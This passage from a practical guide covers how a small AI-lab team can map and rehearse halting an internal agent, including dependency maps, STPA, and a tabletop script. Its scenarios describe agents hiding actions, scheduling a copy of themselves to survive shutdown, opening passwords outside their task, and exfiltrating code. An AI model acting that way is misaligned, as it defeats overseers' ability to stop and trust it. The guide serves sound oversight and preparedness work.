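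When a drill finds a fault, the owner of the faulty system should hear about it first. In Datadog's *The journey to chaos engineering begins with a single step* (2017), Burns describes how this worked well at Twilio. Game days led his team to measure the other services it relied on, and one performed worse than expected. The team took the matter to that service's product manager, who said the service had never been meant for such use and advised choosing another. The team changed its design before launch, and nobody had to defend a failure in front of senior staff.

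Embarrassment is a practical obstacle. Wong remembers that his engineers were nervous before their first game day because they didn't want others to see what they couldn't do, though afterwards they asked to hold one every week. Burns warns that staff who don't feel safe will lie about how much damage an incident caused. In Wong and Burns, he recommends asking "How are we surprised?" instead of a question that sends people looking for a culprit. Telling the owner about a finding first gives them time to correct a misunderstanding and perhaps report the repair along with the fault. The team should say when it will circulate its report, so that telling the owner first doesn't become a way to bury the finding. It should also tell the security team at once about any hole that an attacker or an agent could use now.

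### No sponsor does not mean no consent

The example team can do without an executive who champions its work. It can't do without permission from the people who own what it touches. It should follow three rules, however urgent it thinks its work is:

- It does not touch systems it doesn't own, unless the owner has agreed to that particular drill.
- It does not run surprise tests on live systems.
- It does not hide a drill from security staff.

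An unauthorised drill can look like sabotage. In August 2018, two technology companies warned the US Democratic National Committee about a website that imitated the login page for its national voter database. Party officials feared an attack and contacted federal law enforcement. According to Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, a contractor hired by Michigan's Democrats to test security had built the site. The committee's security chief, Bob Lord, praised the contractor's skill and said he wanted to encourage such tests, but complained that the testers hadn't notified the people who needed to know.

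Someone who interferes with AI training without permission can expect less generosity. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training. The company later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to Chen in the *South China Morning Post*. ByteDance alleged sabotage, and nobody claimed that the intern was running a drill. But if an employee stops a training job without authority, the logs will look much the same whatever the motive, and explaining afterwards that it was a drill will sound like an excuse.

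Wong and Burns tell one story that seems to favour secrecy, but the five are in a different position. At the clothing company Stitch Fix, the team that ran the software platform built in a program that shut down machines at random. When engineers asked why their software kept vanishing, the platform team told them that this sometimes happens and that they should plan for it. It revealed the truth three months later, after every application on the platform had been through the test. The platform team owned the machines, and the software on them was normally required to cope with losing some. The five own neither the serving systems nor the training cluster. After the escapes of 2026, a lab's security staff also have good reason to treat an unexplained shutdown as the work of an intruder or an agent.

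Rules from outside the company may also require permission. According to the software news site InfoQ, the payment-card standard PCI DSS, the auditing standard SOC 2 and most banking regulations require formal approval before anyone deliberately degrades a live system. Many teams learn this only when an auditor records their experiment as a fault. A lab that holds SOC 2 certification or sells to banks may well already have an approval process that the five can use.

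The team should get consent even to test its own monitor. If the five plant a harmless action to see whether the monitor flags it, the flag goes to the security team's on-call staff, who may wake colleagues or cut off an innocent user. Before the drill, the team should send a short written notice giving the time, the systems involved, what the five will do and a phone number for stopping the drill, then wait for a reply before starting. Slack announces its exercises in a channel of more than 700 people. A small team can tell fewer people, as long as it tells whoever would respond to the alarm.

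### What needs an executive

The decision to halt a model is the most important thing a five-person team can't rehearse alone. The team can practise noticing a problem, gathering the evidence, writing the request and finding the right phone number. They can also practise the steps that follow a halt order on a test copy. A colleague can play the chief executive in a tabletop, but with no money at stake, the colleague's answer is weak evidence of what the real executive would do.

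The same goes for cutting off a large customer, overruling a research leader who objects, or deciding what to tell a regulator. These choices depend on how particular people weigh money, delay and danger, which a stand-in has to guess. The five may not be able to test practical details either. To find out how quickly an executive answers a call at night, they would have to call one, and that needs the executive's consent too.

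They also shouldn't count on pressure from employees to fill this gap. Greenblatt, who developed many of the ideas in the "ten people" scenario with Shlegeris, doubts that ordinary employees have much influence on high-stakes decisions by pressing leadership, though he allows that empirical evidence could change the minds of Anthropic's leaders. Drill results are modest evidence, but a finding like "We could stop the test job in five minutes, but nobody in the room knew who may order it" is hard to dismiss, and an executive can respond to it without accepting any particular view of AI risk.

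The team can then ask an executive for twenty minutes to settle one question, such as who may order a halt when the usual person is on a plane. Until someone with that authority takes part in a drill, the team should record the time from the first signal to the halt order as unknown.

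## Finding the hidden dependencies of an intervention

A hidden dependency is a person, permission, tool or system that an intervention needs but the runbook omits. One example is an executive who must give a halt order but is on a plane when the lab needs it. A small team can find many of these dependencies at their desks before asking anyone else to join a drill.

Runbooks leave out dependencies because an engineer usually writes one by carrying out the procedure with their own permissions, on a day when everything else works, and then recording what they did. Suppose a runbook for halting a training run has three steps: open the cluster's control page, find the run, and press stop. The author had already logged in, belonged to the group that may stop other people's jobs, and knew the run by its nickname. The company's network and login service were working. A colleague who follows the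 same steps at night, during an attack on the network, may have none of that.

Rereading a runbook does little to help its author find hidden dependencies. An author who already has a necessary permission sees no error message, so nothing prompts them to list the permission. More gaps appear as staff leave and teams replace their tools. System diagrams have the same weakness. In an article on its reliability engineering, Google says its own architecture models grow too complex to analyse and are "almost always either incomplete or out of date".

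### Two outages that blocked their own repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers found that their recovery tools needed the network they were trying to recover. Facebook (2021) explained that a routine maintenance command had disconnected its backbone, the network that links its data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, could no longer contact the data centres, so they stopped advertising their location to the internet, as they were designed to. Nobody outside could then find Facebook.

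Facebook's engineers couldn't connect to the data centres in the normal way, and the separate emergency connection was down too. Many of their tools for investigating outages had stopped working without DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down, first at the doors and then at the machines. The outage lasted about six hours, according to the company talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

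Facebook had rehearsed for large failures with "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. This practice helped late in the outage, when engineers had to restore services. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have caused new crashes. The engineers brought services back without another widespread failure. But no storm had simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so the drills had not shown that the emergency connection would fail with it. Facebook still judged its strict security to be worth a slower recovery from a rare event. An AI lab that tightly secures its training clusters faces the same tradeoff.

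OpenAI locked itself out in a similar way on 11 December 2024. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how the company installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements, across all its clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines began sending resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software that administers a cluster, and overwhelmed it. Engineers were locked out because they needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service.

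OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., three minutes after the first alerts. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, so for more than four hours they knew what to remove but couldn't remove it everywhere. A trial the day before had gone well because the problem only appeared in clusters above a certain size. During the rollout, machines kept using saved DNS records for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the change spread. OpenAI had no "break-glass" access, an emergency route that works when the normal one doesn't. It promised to build one and to hold regular exercises in replacing a whole cluster quickly.

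Like the telemetry, a monitor is software that a lab may add to many machines at once, so it could cause the same kind of lockout. Anyone trying to halt a model through the control plane that afternoon would probably have had as much trouble as the engineers trying to remove the telemetry.

### Five kinds of dependency

An intervention may depend on people, authority, tools and credentials, shared infrastructure, or outside parties. Engineers tend to think of software first, so it helps to go through all five. Google's disaster tests, which Krishnan describes in *Weathering the Unexpected*, exposed gaps in most of these areas. Many of her examples come from a simulated earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, for which testers took down a data centre and disconnected the Mountain View headquarters.

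An intervention can depend on what particular people know and decide. When Google first tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. At an AI lab, only one engineer may know that a certain training run has a second scheduler that restarts it. A halt also depends on the judgement of whoever sees the warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026, weeks before the breach, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents moving through the network and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

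**Authority.** Google's system for tracking approvals survived the simulated earthquake but was useless because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change the list of approvers. In another test, a data centre running on generators had to buy a large amount of diesel without its usual approvers. Nobody on site knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card. A lab might name a deputy to order a halt when the research director is away, then discover that only the director can give the deputy the necessary rights.

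**Tools and credentials** include the halt command, the passwords and permissions for using it, and the runbook. An engineer may have permission to stop jobs on the research cluster but not on the machines that serve customers, and may learn this only when trying to stop a job there. If the runbook is on an internal website and the login service is down, nobody can read it.

**Shared infrastructure** means systems that many procedures rely on, such as login, DNS, chat and the control plane. After the earthquake, Google wanted to redirect alerts to offices elsewhere, but doing so required a system that the outage had affected. Krishnan also described a test in which the testers switched off a building that turned out to contain the paging system. The alerts piled up, and when the test ended, staff received thousands at once and couldn't tell the real alerts from those caused by the drill.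 If a lab runs its monitor on the same cluster as the agents being monitored, halting that cluster would also stop the monitor, and staff would need another way to confirm that the agents had stopped.

An intervention may depend on **outside parties**, such as cloud hosts, customers or any company whose systems the model has reached. A lab that sells its model through a cloud company's platform may need that company's help to withdraw it. Customers who have built the model into hospital or bank software may need warning first. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face to revoke credentials after the July incident, and learned that they had already been revoked.

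### Mapping an intervention link by link

To make a map, the team writes the intervention as a chain of six links: signal, decision, command, effect, proof and reversal. It asks who or what each link needs, using the five kinds as prompts. Then it asks what happens if that person or thing is missing, or if the incident itself has affected it.

People often forget to ask whether the incident itself could disable something the intervention depends on. For example, if an agent has stolen an administrator's password, security staff may disable that administrator's account, which may be the one used to stop jobs. A backup plan for a sick colleague can miss this because it assumes that the illness is unrelated to the emergency.

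A first map for halting an internal agent might look like this:

| Link | What it needs | If that is missing | If the incident has affected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A monitor that receives the agent's commands, and an on-call engineer | A second engineer gets the alert after ten minutes | The agent may be hiding its actions, so silence proves little |
| Decision | Someone who may order a halt | A named deputy decides | Agents may be able to read the chat channel, so staff use the phone |
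| Command | An engineer with the right permission, and a working control page | A second engineer has the same permission | The login service may be down, so the team needs a separate emergency account |
| Effect | A scheduler that stops every copy and doesn't relaunch any | Staff cut the machines' network connections | The agent may have started work under other accounts, so staff search for those |
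| Proof | A record of activity that doesn't come from the control page | Staff check network traffic by hand | The logs may be incomplete, so staff compare two sources |
| Reversal | Saved work, and someone who may approve a restart | Staff restart from an older save | The agent may have altered the saved work, so nothing restarts until someone has checked it |

The team should then ask the same questions about each fallback. The second engineer may log in through the same service as the first, and the deputy may be at the same conference as the director. For every need, the team records the name of the person who confirmed it and the date, or writes "unknown". A five-person team could probably draft this in an afternoon and then ask other teams only about the unknowns.

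The team should fix any dependency it knows is broken before it runs the drill. Google similarly lets a service "prefail" and sit out a test that its owners know it can't survive, since an outage would reveal nothing new. It doesn't let any service "prepass", however confident the owners are that it would survive.

### STPA, a more formal method

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a more thorough way to ask similar questions. Safety engineers use it in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. It builds on the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT, who treats accidents as failures of control. These failures can happen even when every part works as designed. In STPA, a controller (a person, team or program) gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state.

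Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can edit a code repository and browse the web, and the company fears that it will send secret code outside. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that the company won't accept, such as the theft of code, and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them.
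2. Draw who controls what, with commands going one way and feedback the other.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios that would explain each unsafe command.

A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because someone gives it when it does harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon. Mylius examines one command, a shutdown by the "Blue Team", the developers who maintain the safeguards. They might fail to shut the agent down while it is sending out code, shut it down when no code has left, or act too late. They might also keep it switched off long after they have investigated and fixed the problem, which someone writing a halt runbook could easily overlook.

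In Mylius's late-shutdown scenario, a team detects the agent's attempt but waits because the company wants to finish an important project. Possible causes include a belief that closer monitoring will be enough, and security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist. An analyst using the simpler map could write only an approver's name beside "decision", but STPA requires them to explain why an approver who has the evidence might still not act.

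In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) teach the method with a simpler case from Google. They ask why engineers might not roll a faulty service back to its previous version, and look for answers in four places, all of which also apply to a halt.

- **The decision.** The engineers can see the errors but don't act. Perhaps two teams share on-call duty and each expects the other to respond.
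- **The feedback.** The engineers don't see the errors, because the alerts go to the wrong group or get lost among hundreds of others.
- **The path of the command.** The engineer starts a rollback that never arrives. It may be waiting behind routine requests, or the engineer may lack permission and not have looked at the screen that displays the error.
- **The process itself.** The command arrives but doesn't work. Somebody may have cancelled it with a global stop button, or the old version may need another service that the company has since switched off.

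Feedback deserves particular attention because Google finds that its engineers often understand it less well than the path of a command. In 2021, a Google program that trimmed unused computing quotas received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect. A lab would make the same mistake if it switched on a monitor and sent the flags to a mailbox that nobody reads.

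Google says each analysis takes engineer-weeks, while Klein and colleagues put one at 26 engineer-hours. Mylius cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. These figures all come from people who recommend the method. Mylius suggests that a lab try it on one threat with one or two people, who would need a few weeks to learn it even if they already worked in system safety.

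That is a lot of work for the five-person team, but they could borrow the questions without doing the full analysis. They could also copy an exercise from *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026). Participants read a primer for on-call engineers and identified the controller, commands, feedback and process. A halt runbook would work just as well as the primer.

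There is little evidence yet on how much STPA would add at an AI lab. Mylius worked from a published sketch of safeguards, not from a real company's systems, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team can't use it to estimate how likely a halt is to work.

### Ten good links can make a poor chain

A rough calculation helps with that. The six links on the map usually contain smaller ones, and a halt may need ten things to go right:

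1. The monitor flags the behaviour.
2. The alert goes out.
3. The engineer wakes up.
4. The engineer understands the alert.
5. The engineer finds the approver.
6. The approver agrees.
7. The engineer logs in.
8. The account has the right permission.
9. The command gets to the scheduler.
10. The run stays stopped.

Suppose that each of these works 95% of the time and that they fail independently, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all ten work is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

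0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A halt whose links each work 95% of the time would therefore fail about four times in ten. Perfecting a single link only raises the chance of success to 0.95⁹, or 63%. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99.5% of the time. It may be easier to remove links. If the on-call engineer may order a short halt alone, the chain no longer needs an approver, and the chance of success rises to 0.95⁸, or 66%. The 95% is invented, and few labs could give a real figure for any of these links, but the calculation shows that a halt can be unreliable even if each link seems dependable when checked separately.

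The links are not independent if several of them share a login system. Suppose five of the ten need it and fail only when it does. Then only six things can fail separately, the login system and the other five links, so the chance of success is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Sharing raises the chance of success because the five links that need the login system now fail together. But the 95% applies to ordinary days. If the incident has damaged the login system so that it works only half the time, the chance drops to 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or about 39%, and no improvement to the other five links can raise it above 50%.

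Shared dependencies are especially harmful to backups. If a lab has two independent ways to send a halt command and each works 95% of the time, both fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If both need the same login system, and that system's failure is the usual reason they stop working, both fail nearly 5% of the time, almost twenty times as often. Facebook's backup emergency connection failed along with its main network.

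An expert can be a shared dependency too. If one engineer answers the alerts, knows about the second scheduler and is the only person who can confirm that a run has stopped, three links in the intervention fail when that engineer's phone runs out of battery.

### What only a drill finds

A dependency map includes only what somebody thought to ask about. In an early test of Google's emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan. In a later test, more than 100 people did, but the conference line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, which played music to everyone, and the organisers realised they had no way to remove a caller. A team mapping the plan would probably have listed the conference line and checked it off without discovering either problem.

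Limits on size are easy to miss because the tool works in small trials. Robbins has seen companies try to install software on 1,000 new machines with a tool that wasn't built for that many. In one of Google's tests, the testers switched off a data centre, and many of its machines would not come back online. Engineers took a night and a day to discover that the network had run out of temporary addresses for the machines. In another test, the testers cut off a network in São Paulo, which broke Google's links in Mexico through a dependency nobody had known about.

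A map made in advance also can't include what people will improvise. During the earthquake test, some Google teams moved their services from the lost data centre to their own workstations. Then the testers disconnected the campus where the workstations were. Login systems also failed in ways few had anticipated, which locked most teams out of their machines. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

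A dry run will miss some dependencies, since a test copy may have different settings from the live system or, like OpenAI's staging cluster, be too small. Even so, the team should map the dependencies before it holds any drill. If a halt drill stops at the login page because nobody checked who has an account, the command, the scheduler and the proof all go untested.

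## Running a tabletop exercise

A team's first dependency map is likely to contain several entries marked "unknown". A tabletop exercise can settle some of them, because the people who might know the answers sit in one room and explain what they would do. Two American guides describe how to organise one. Grance and colleagues recommend starting to plan at least a month ahead, or three months for a large exercise. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists 14 steps, from three months before the exercise to a final report about two months after it.

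A five-person team needs far less preparation, but it can follow the same order:

1. Choose one question for the exercise to answer.
2. Pick participants who would really act in such an incident.
3. Write a short scenario and the injects.
4. Appoint a facilitator and a note-taker.
5. Run the exercise.
6. Debrief the same day, before anyone leaves.

### Planning the exercise

Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Hurley that he asks every client why they want one. "To be better prepared" wouldn't help him choose a scenario or a guest list. The example team might ask, "On a Friday evening, could we cut off an internal agent within 30 minutes if the researcher using it objected?" That question would settle most of the later choices and give the team a time to compare its answers with. People in a tabletop only estimate times, so the team would have to check those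 estimates in a dry run.

*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly Czech undergraduates, found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover what interested them and miss what the trainees lacked. AI safety staff are probably prone to the same mistake, because a plotting swarm of agents is more fun to write about than a missing permission. Labs do have reason to consider swarms. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that the scenarios companies are discussing include a swarm that escapes an internal testing environment. But a small team will learn more from an exercise on an "unknown" on its own map.

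**Technical staff or decision-makers.** CISA wants players who have the authority to speak for the group they represent. The engineer who receives the alerts is a better choice than that engineer's manager for an exercise on how to cut off an agent, but the team needs the manager if the question is who may order the cutoff. Grance and colleagues recommend exercising senior and operational staff separately at first, because their responsibilities differ, and then together to test how well they coordinate. Separate sessions may also make it easier for an engineer to admit that a runbook is wrong. The example team has no executive to invite, so it starts with technical staff and saves its questions about authority for whoever can answer them.

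**One team or several.** A single team can quickly find the gaps in its own runbook, but it tends to assume that other teams will do their part. Inviting several teams tests the handovers between them but takes more time and organisation. CISA suggests keeping 25 to 30 players in one group if facilitators are scarce, or otherwise seating people at separate tables by function, each with its own facilitator. The example team can test its most important handover by inviting one on-call security engineer.

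Participants should know the date, length and purpose beforehand, but not the injects. An unannounced session would also test whether people can be reached, but it would interrupt their other work and probably lose the team some goodwill. As a compromise, participants could agree to a two-week window and let the facilitator choose the hour.

The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues call it a common misconception that a scenario must be very detailed to work, because participants given a long one often spend their time dissecting it. A paragraph is enough if it is accurate. If it mentions a log that doesn't exist, the engineers will rightly stop to argue. Someone who knows the system and isn't taking part should check it for accuracy first.

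The facilitator leads the discussion and keeps any one person from dominating it. Vykopal and colleagues add that a good facilitator brings out disagreement and slows down a group that agrees too early. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells note-takers to record who made each decision, what prompted it, how they reached it, and who will carry out any solution and by when. Note-takers must not prompt the players or answer for them. CISA also keeps planners out of the game because they know what is coming, so two of the example team's five members can't play.

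### Writing an inject that tests a dependency

For each inject, Grance and colleagues write down when it arrives, who sends it, who receives it, how it is delivered, and the exact text. Their example is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. The recovery plan depended on the tapes arriving on time, so the players have to work out what to do without them.

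To write an inject that tests a dependency, the team picks one from its dependency map, removes it for an ordinary reason, and delivers the news as a player would receive it. Suppose the map shows that only one administrator can disable the account an agent uses. It is better to wait until a player says they would call the administrator, and then say that the administrator is unavailable. Announcing earlier that "nobody with the right permission is available" would reveal the dependency the players were supposed to discover.

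| Part of the inject | Example |
|---|---|
| When | As soon as a player names the administrator |
| To whom | That player |
| From whom | The administrator's email account |
| Means | An automatic reply, printed on paper |
| Text | "I'm on a flight until 06:40 on Saturday and can't read messages. If it's urgent, try the platform team." |
| Dependency tested | Permission to disable the agent's account |
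| Expected response | The player names a second person with the permission, or knows how to use an emergency account |
| If no player names the administrator | After ten minutes, the facilitator asks who can disable the account, and the note-taker records that nobody knew |

Organisers easily forget the last row. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers naturally think in stories and have trouble planning for an expected action that never happens.

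The reason for the absence should be ordinary. A consultant who runs exercises for energy companies told Hurley that in one of her scenarios the chief information officer was stuck in an elevator. She also combines a cyberattack with a storm, because a hostile state would strike when a utility is weakest. A lab might set its incident in the week of a product launch, when the people who can approve an interruption are busy and reluctant to approve one.

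If the players name someone as a fallback, the facilitator should test that choice with questions such as "How do you know she has the permission?" If the facilitator says she is on a plane too, the players learn only that the facilitator can always win.

### A 90-minute script

Ninety minutes is short for a tabletop exercise. Grance and colleagues give two to eight hours as typical, and CISA's packages allow four hours. However, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. Vykopal and colleagues cite six ransomware exercises of 20 to 70 minutes that 90 decision-makers found valuable but too short. Ninety minutes should be enough for one narrow question, though some matters will be left over.

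In this script, two members of the example team run the exercise, and three others play with the security engineer. Preparation takes 4 person-hours, the session takes 9 (6 people × 1.5 hours), and the write-up takes 2, for a total of 15. The incident and the sample answers are invented.

**Briefing (minutes 0 to 10).** The facilitator reads out the question about cutting off an agent in 30 minutes and explains the rules. Players answer as themselves, with the access they have today. They may look things up but may not change anything. "I don't know" is a useful answer. Every written message carries the word "exercise", so that nobody who finds one later mistakes it for a real alert, and a real alert ends the session. The facilitator then reads the scenario:

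> It is 18:40 on a Friday. An internal agent has been cleaning research data since this morning. The researcher who started it told it to make sure the work was done by Monday, then left for the weekend.

**Inject 1 (minutes 10 to 30).** The security engineer receives a printed alert:

> The severity is medium. The agent has scheduled a job under a shared account. The job will start a second copy of the agent if the first one stops.

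A careful engineer might set up the same job so that a crash didn't ruin the weekend's work. An agent trying to survive a shutdown might do so too. The players can't settle the matter from the alert, and the facilitator shouldn't settle it for them. The facilitator asks:

- Who sees this alert, on what device, and how soon?
- What would you look at first, and can you open it from home?
- What would make you treat this as an incident?
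- Whom would you tell now?

In a good answer, the player says who will act, what evidence they will check and when they will decide. The security engineer might say, "It comes to my phone. I'd open the command log on my laptop and see whether the second copy has started. If it has, or if I can't tell by seven, I'd call it an incident and page the backup engineer." "We'd keep an eye on it" is a poor answer because it doesn't specify who would watch or for how long. "That's obviously just a retry job" is also poor, even if true, unless the player can name evidence that would change their mind.

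**Inject 2 (minutes 30 to 50).** The time in the story is now 19:10.

> The second copy is running. It has opened a folder of passwords that the cleaning task doesn't need. The researcher texts: "Probably looking for the database login. Please don't kill it, I'd lose a week's work."

The questions turn to authority and permission:

- Who may cut off the agent over the researcher's objection?
- What exactly would you disable, and who is able to do it?
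- What else uses the shared account?
- At what time would the agent actually lose its access?

When a player names the administrator, the facilitator hands over the administrator's automatic reply, which says they are on a flight. A strong player might then say, "The runbook lets whoever is on call suspend an account for two hours without asking. The platform team's on-call engineer can do it, and here's the number. Two nightly jobs use the same account, so I'd warn their owners." "We'd escalate to leadership" is a weak answer because it doesn't include a name, a phone number or a plan for when nobody answers.

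Leaving the agent running for ten more minutes to gather evidence is a good answer if players can say who makes the decision, what they will watch, and what would make them stop waiting. Players don't have to be as cautious as the facilitator, because the exercise tests whether they can reach and carry out a decision.

**Inject 3 (minutes 50 to 70).** If the players haven't cut off the agent, the facilitator announces that the head of security has ordered the cutoff, then moves the story to 20:00.

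> The platform team disabled the shared account at 19:50. The control page shows no agents running. The network log shows traffic from that account at 19:54. A research director writes, "Is it over? Can we restart tonight?"

The facilitator asks:

- How would you show that every copy has stopped?
- Which of your records doesn't come from the control page?
- Who may approve a restart, and what must they see first?
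- Who takes over at midnight, and what do you tell them?

On some systems, an open session continues for a while after somebody disables the account. So a good answer might be, "I can't tell you it has stopped. I'd ask the network engineer to block those machines, then check the traffic again in 15 minutes. Nobody restarts anything until someone has read the log." A player who says that the control page is clear and everyone can go home has ignored the network log. If a player agrees to restart because a director asked, the team has learned something it needed to know about authority.

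**Debrief (minutes 70 to 90).** Each player spends two minutes writing down what surprised them, so that the most confident speaker doesn't decide what everyone remembers. The facilitator then returns to the question and adds up the players' estimates. Suppose they allowed 5 minutes to notice the alert, 15 to read the log, 20 to find somebody who could give the order, and 15 to find somebody with the permission. The total is 55 minutes, almost twice the target, including 35 minutes spent looking for people.

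CISA's debrief questions cover what went well, what gaps appeared and what should happen next. The group gives each gap an owner and a date while the owner is in the room. If the owner is absent, somebody agrees to approach them. Holding the debrief right after the exercise also lets the note-taker clear up anything they missed. Afterwards the facilitator and note-taker compare notes, and CISA suggests they name three strengths and three weaknesses.

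### What government exercises have found about AI incidents

In the AI exercises with published accounts, participants have mostly rehearsed what governments would do. In June 2024, CISA held what it described as the first federal tabletop with private companies about AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that they worked through how to cooperate and share information during a response. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) says the participants came from US agencies, foreign governments and companies including OpenAI and Nvidia.

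CISA did not disclose what the incident was, and it published little about what went wrong. The exercise and a second one, hosted by the data company Scale AI, helped shape a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. CISA says about 150 specialists attended the two. Outsiders can read the playbook, but they can't tell which parts came from failures during the exercises. A team that wants colleagues to learn from its exercise should record each failure alongside the fix.

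A non-government exercise came closer to the example team's problem. The scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), run at a symposium in Washington in April 2025, began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. Participants played foreign governments and bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. One participant remarked afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, an opinion about the government's plans, not the lab's.

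The fullest findings come from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but this gave them no control over copies of the second model.

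Shamir and colleagues count six recurring issues, though their list has seven:

- when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis instead of a routine problem
- how to act against a developer that the state has publicly backed
- how to manage a model's risks when only its developer can assess them
- how to prevent misuse of open-weight models
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use a crisis to build lasting institutions
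- how much to share with allies, and possibly with adversaries

The findings record what officials discussed and asked for, so they are better evidence of where a group gets stuck than of which remedy works.

A single team faces the same problem of deciding when something is a crisis. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. An on-call engineer with an odd alert on a Friday evening could lose half an hour the same way. The team can write a threshold before the exercise and see whether the players use it.

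The US agencies' October 2026 guidance offers definitions to start from. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. It defines a near-miss as an event that was not a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Such wording would be hard to apply in the Friday scenario. The researcher told the agent to make sure the work got done, so players could argue over whether the backup job was "uninstructed". Under the guidance, an action also counts as instructed if an attacker planted the instruction in something the agent read. An engineer at 19:10 usually can't make that distinction, though an investigator may need it later. A plainer rule, such as "any agent that opens passwords outside its task loses its access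 until somebody has checked", would make it quicker to decide when to act.

Two other findings apply here with some adjustment. The officials had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, much as the players have to rely on the researcher's text message, and both groups need evidence from someone with less at stake. The officials also found that giving specific, practical information to the people most exposed was more useful than issuing a broad warning or staying silent. In the script, those people are the owners of the two nightly jobs. A looser parallel is that the state found it hard to act against a company it had funded, and a lab may hesitate to interrupt a project its leaders have praised in public.

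A small team can leave the remaining issues to governments, because it can't negotiate with allies, defend a power grid or recall a rival's open-weight model. An exercise about those things wouldn't help the team cut off an agent.

### How tabletop exercises fail

Many exercises fail because nobody stated their purpose in advance. In the debrief, participants agree that the session was useful but can't name anything to repair. To prevent this, the organisers can write down beforehand one result that would count as bad news, such as "nobody in the room can name a second person with the required permission". If they can't think of one, the purpose is still too vague.

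A scenario may also be too easy. If the alert is clear and comes during working hours, and everybody answers the phone, the players will recite the runbook and learn little. The facilitator can try the scenario on a colleague who won't be playing. If that person solves it in five minutes, it needs more ambiguity or a missing dependency.

Senior people often answer for others. A manager says, "The on-call engineer would revoke the key", and the on-call engineer doesn't mention that they have never had access to the page for revoking keys. The facilitator can put each question to the person who would do the work, and hear from the most junior person first. If a manager still keeps answering, the facilitator can use an inject that puts the manager on a flight and unreachable, so that the others have to respond without them, as they might in a real incident.

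"We would call security" is perhaps the most common empty answer. It sounds responsible and may be correct, but the facilitator should keep asking questions until the player names a specific action or identifies something they don't know. These questions should include which number the player would call, who answers it at seven on a Friday, what the player would ask that person to do, and whether that person could do it. The player can look up the number during the exercise. If the search takes four minutes, or the number is for the desk phone of someone who left in March, the note-taker should write that down.

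## Running a live game day safely

A player in a tabletop exercise can discover a dead phone number by looking it up, but other faults stay hidden until somebody uses the real system. An engineer may say they would use the emergency account without knowing that its password expired last month. A command in the runbook may have stopped working when another team renamed an option. An alert may go out on time to a chat channel that everyone has muted.

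People also have trouble estimating how long tasks take. Haney (2015), in *Failure Is Not an Option*, describes a planned weekend of network maintenance at Google's headquarters. His storage team had more than a month's warning and spent weeks preparing. It still took five people nine hours to switch the file servers to a backup site and test each one. He asks what the same job would look like with less than an hour to prepare.

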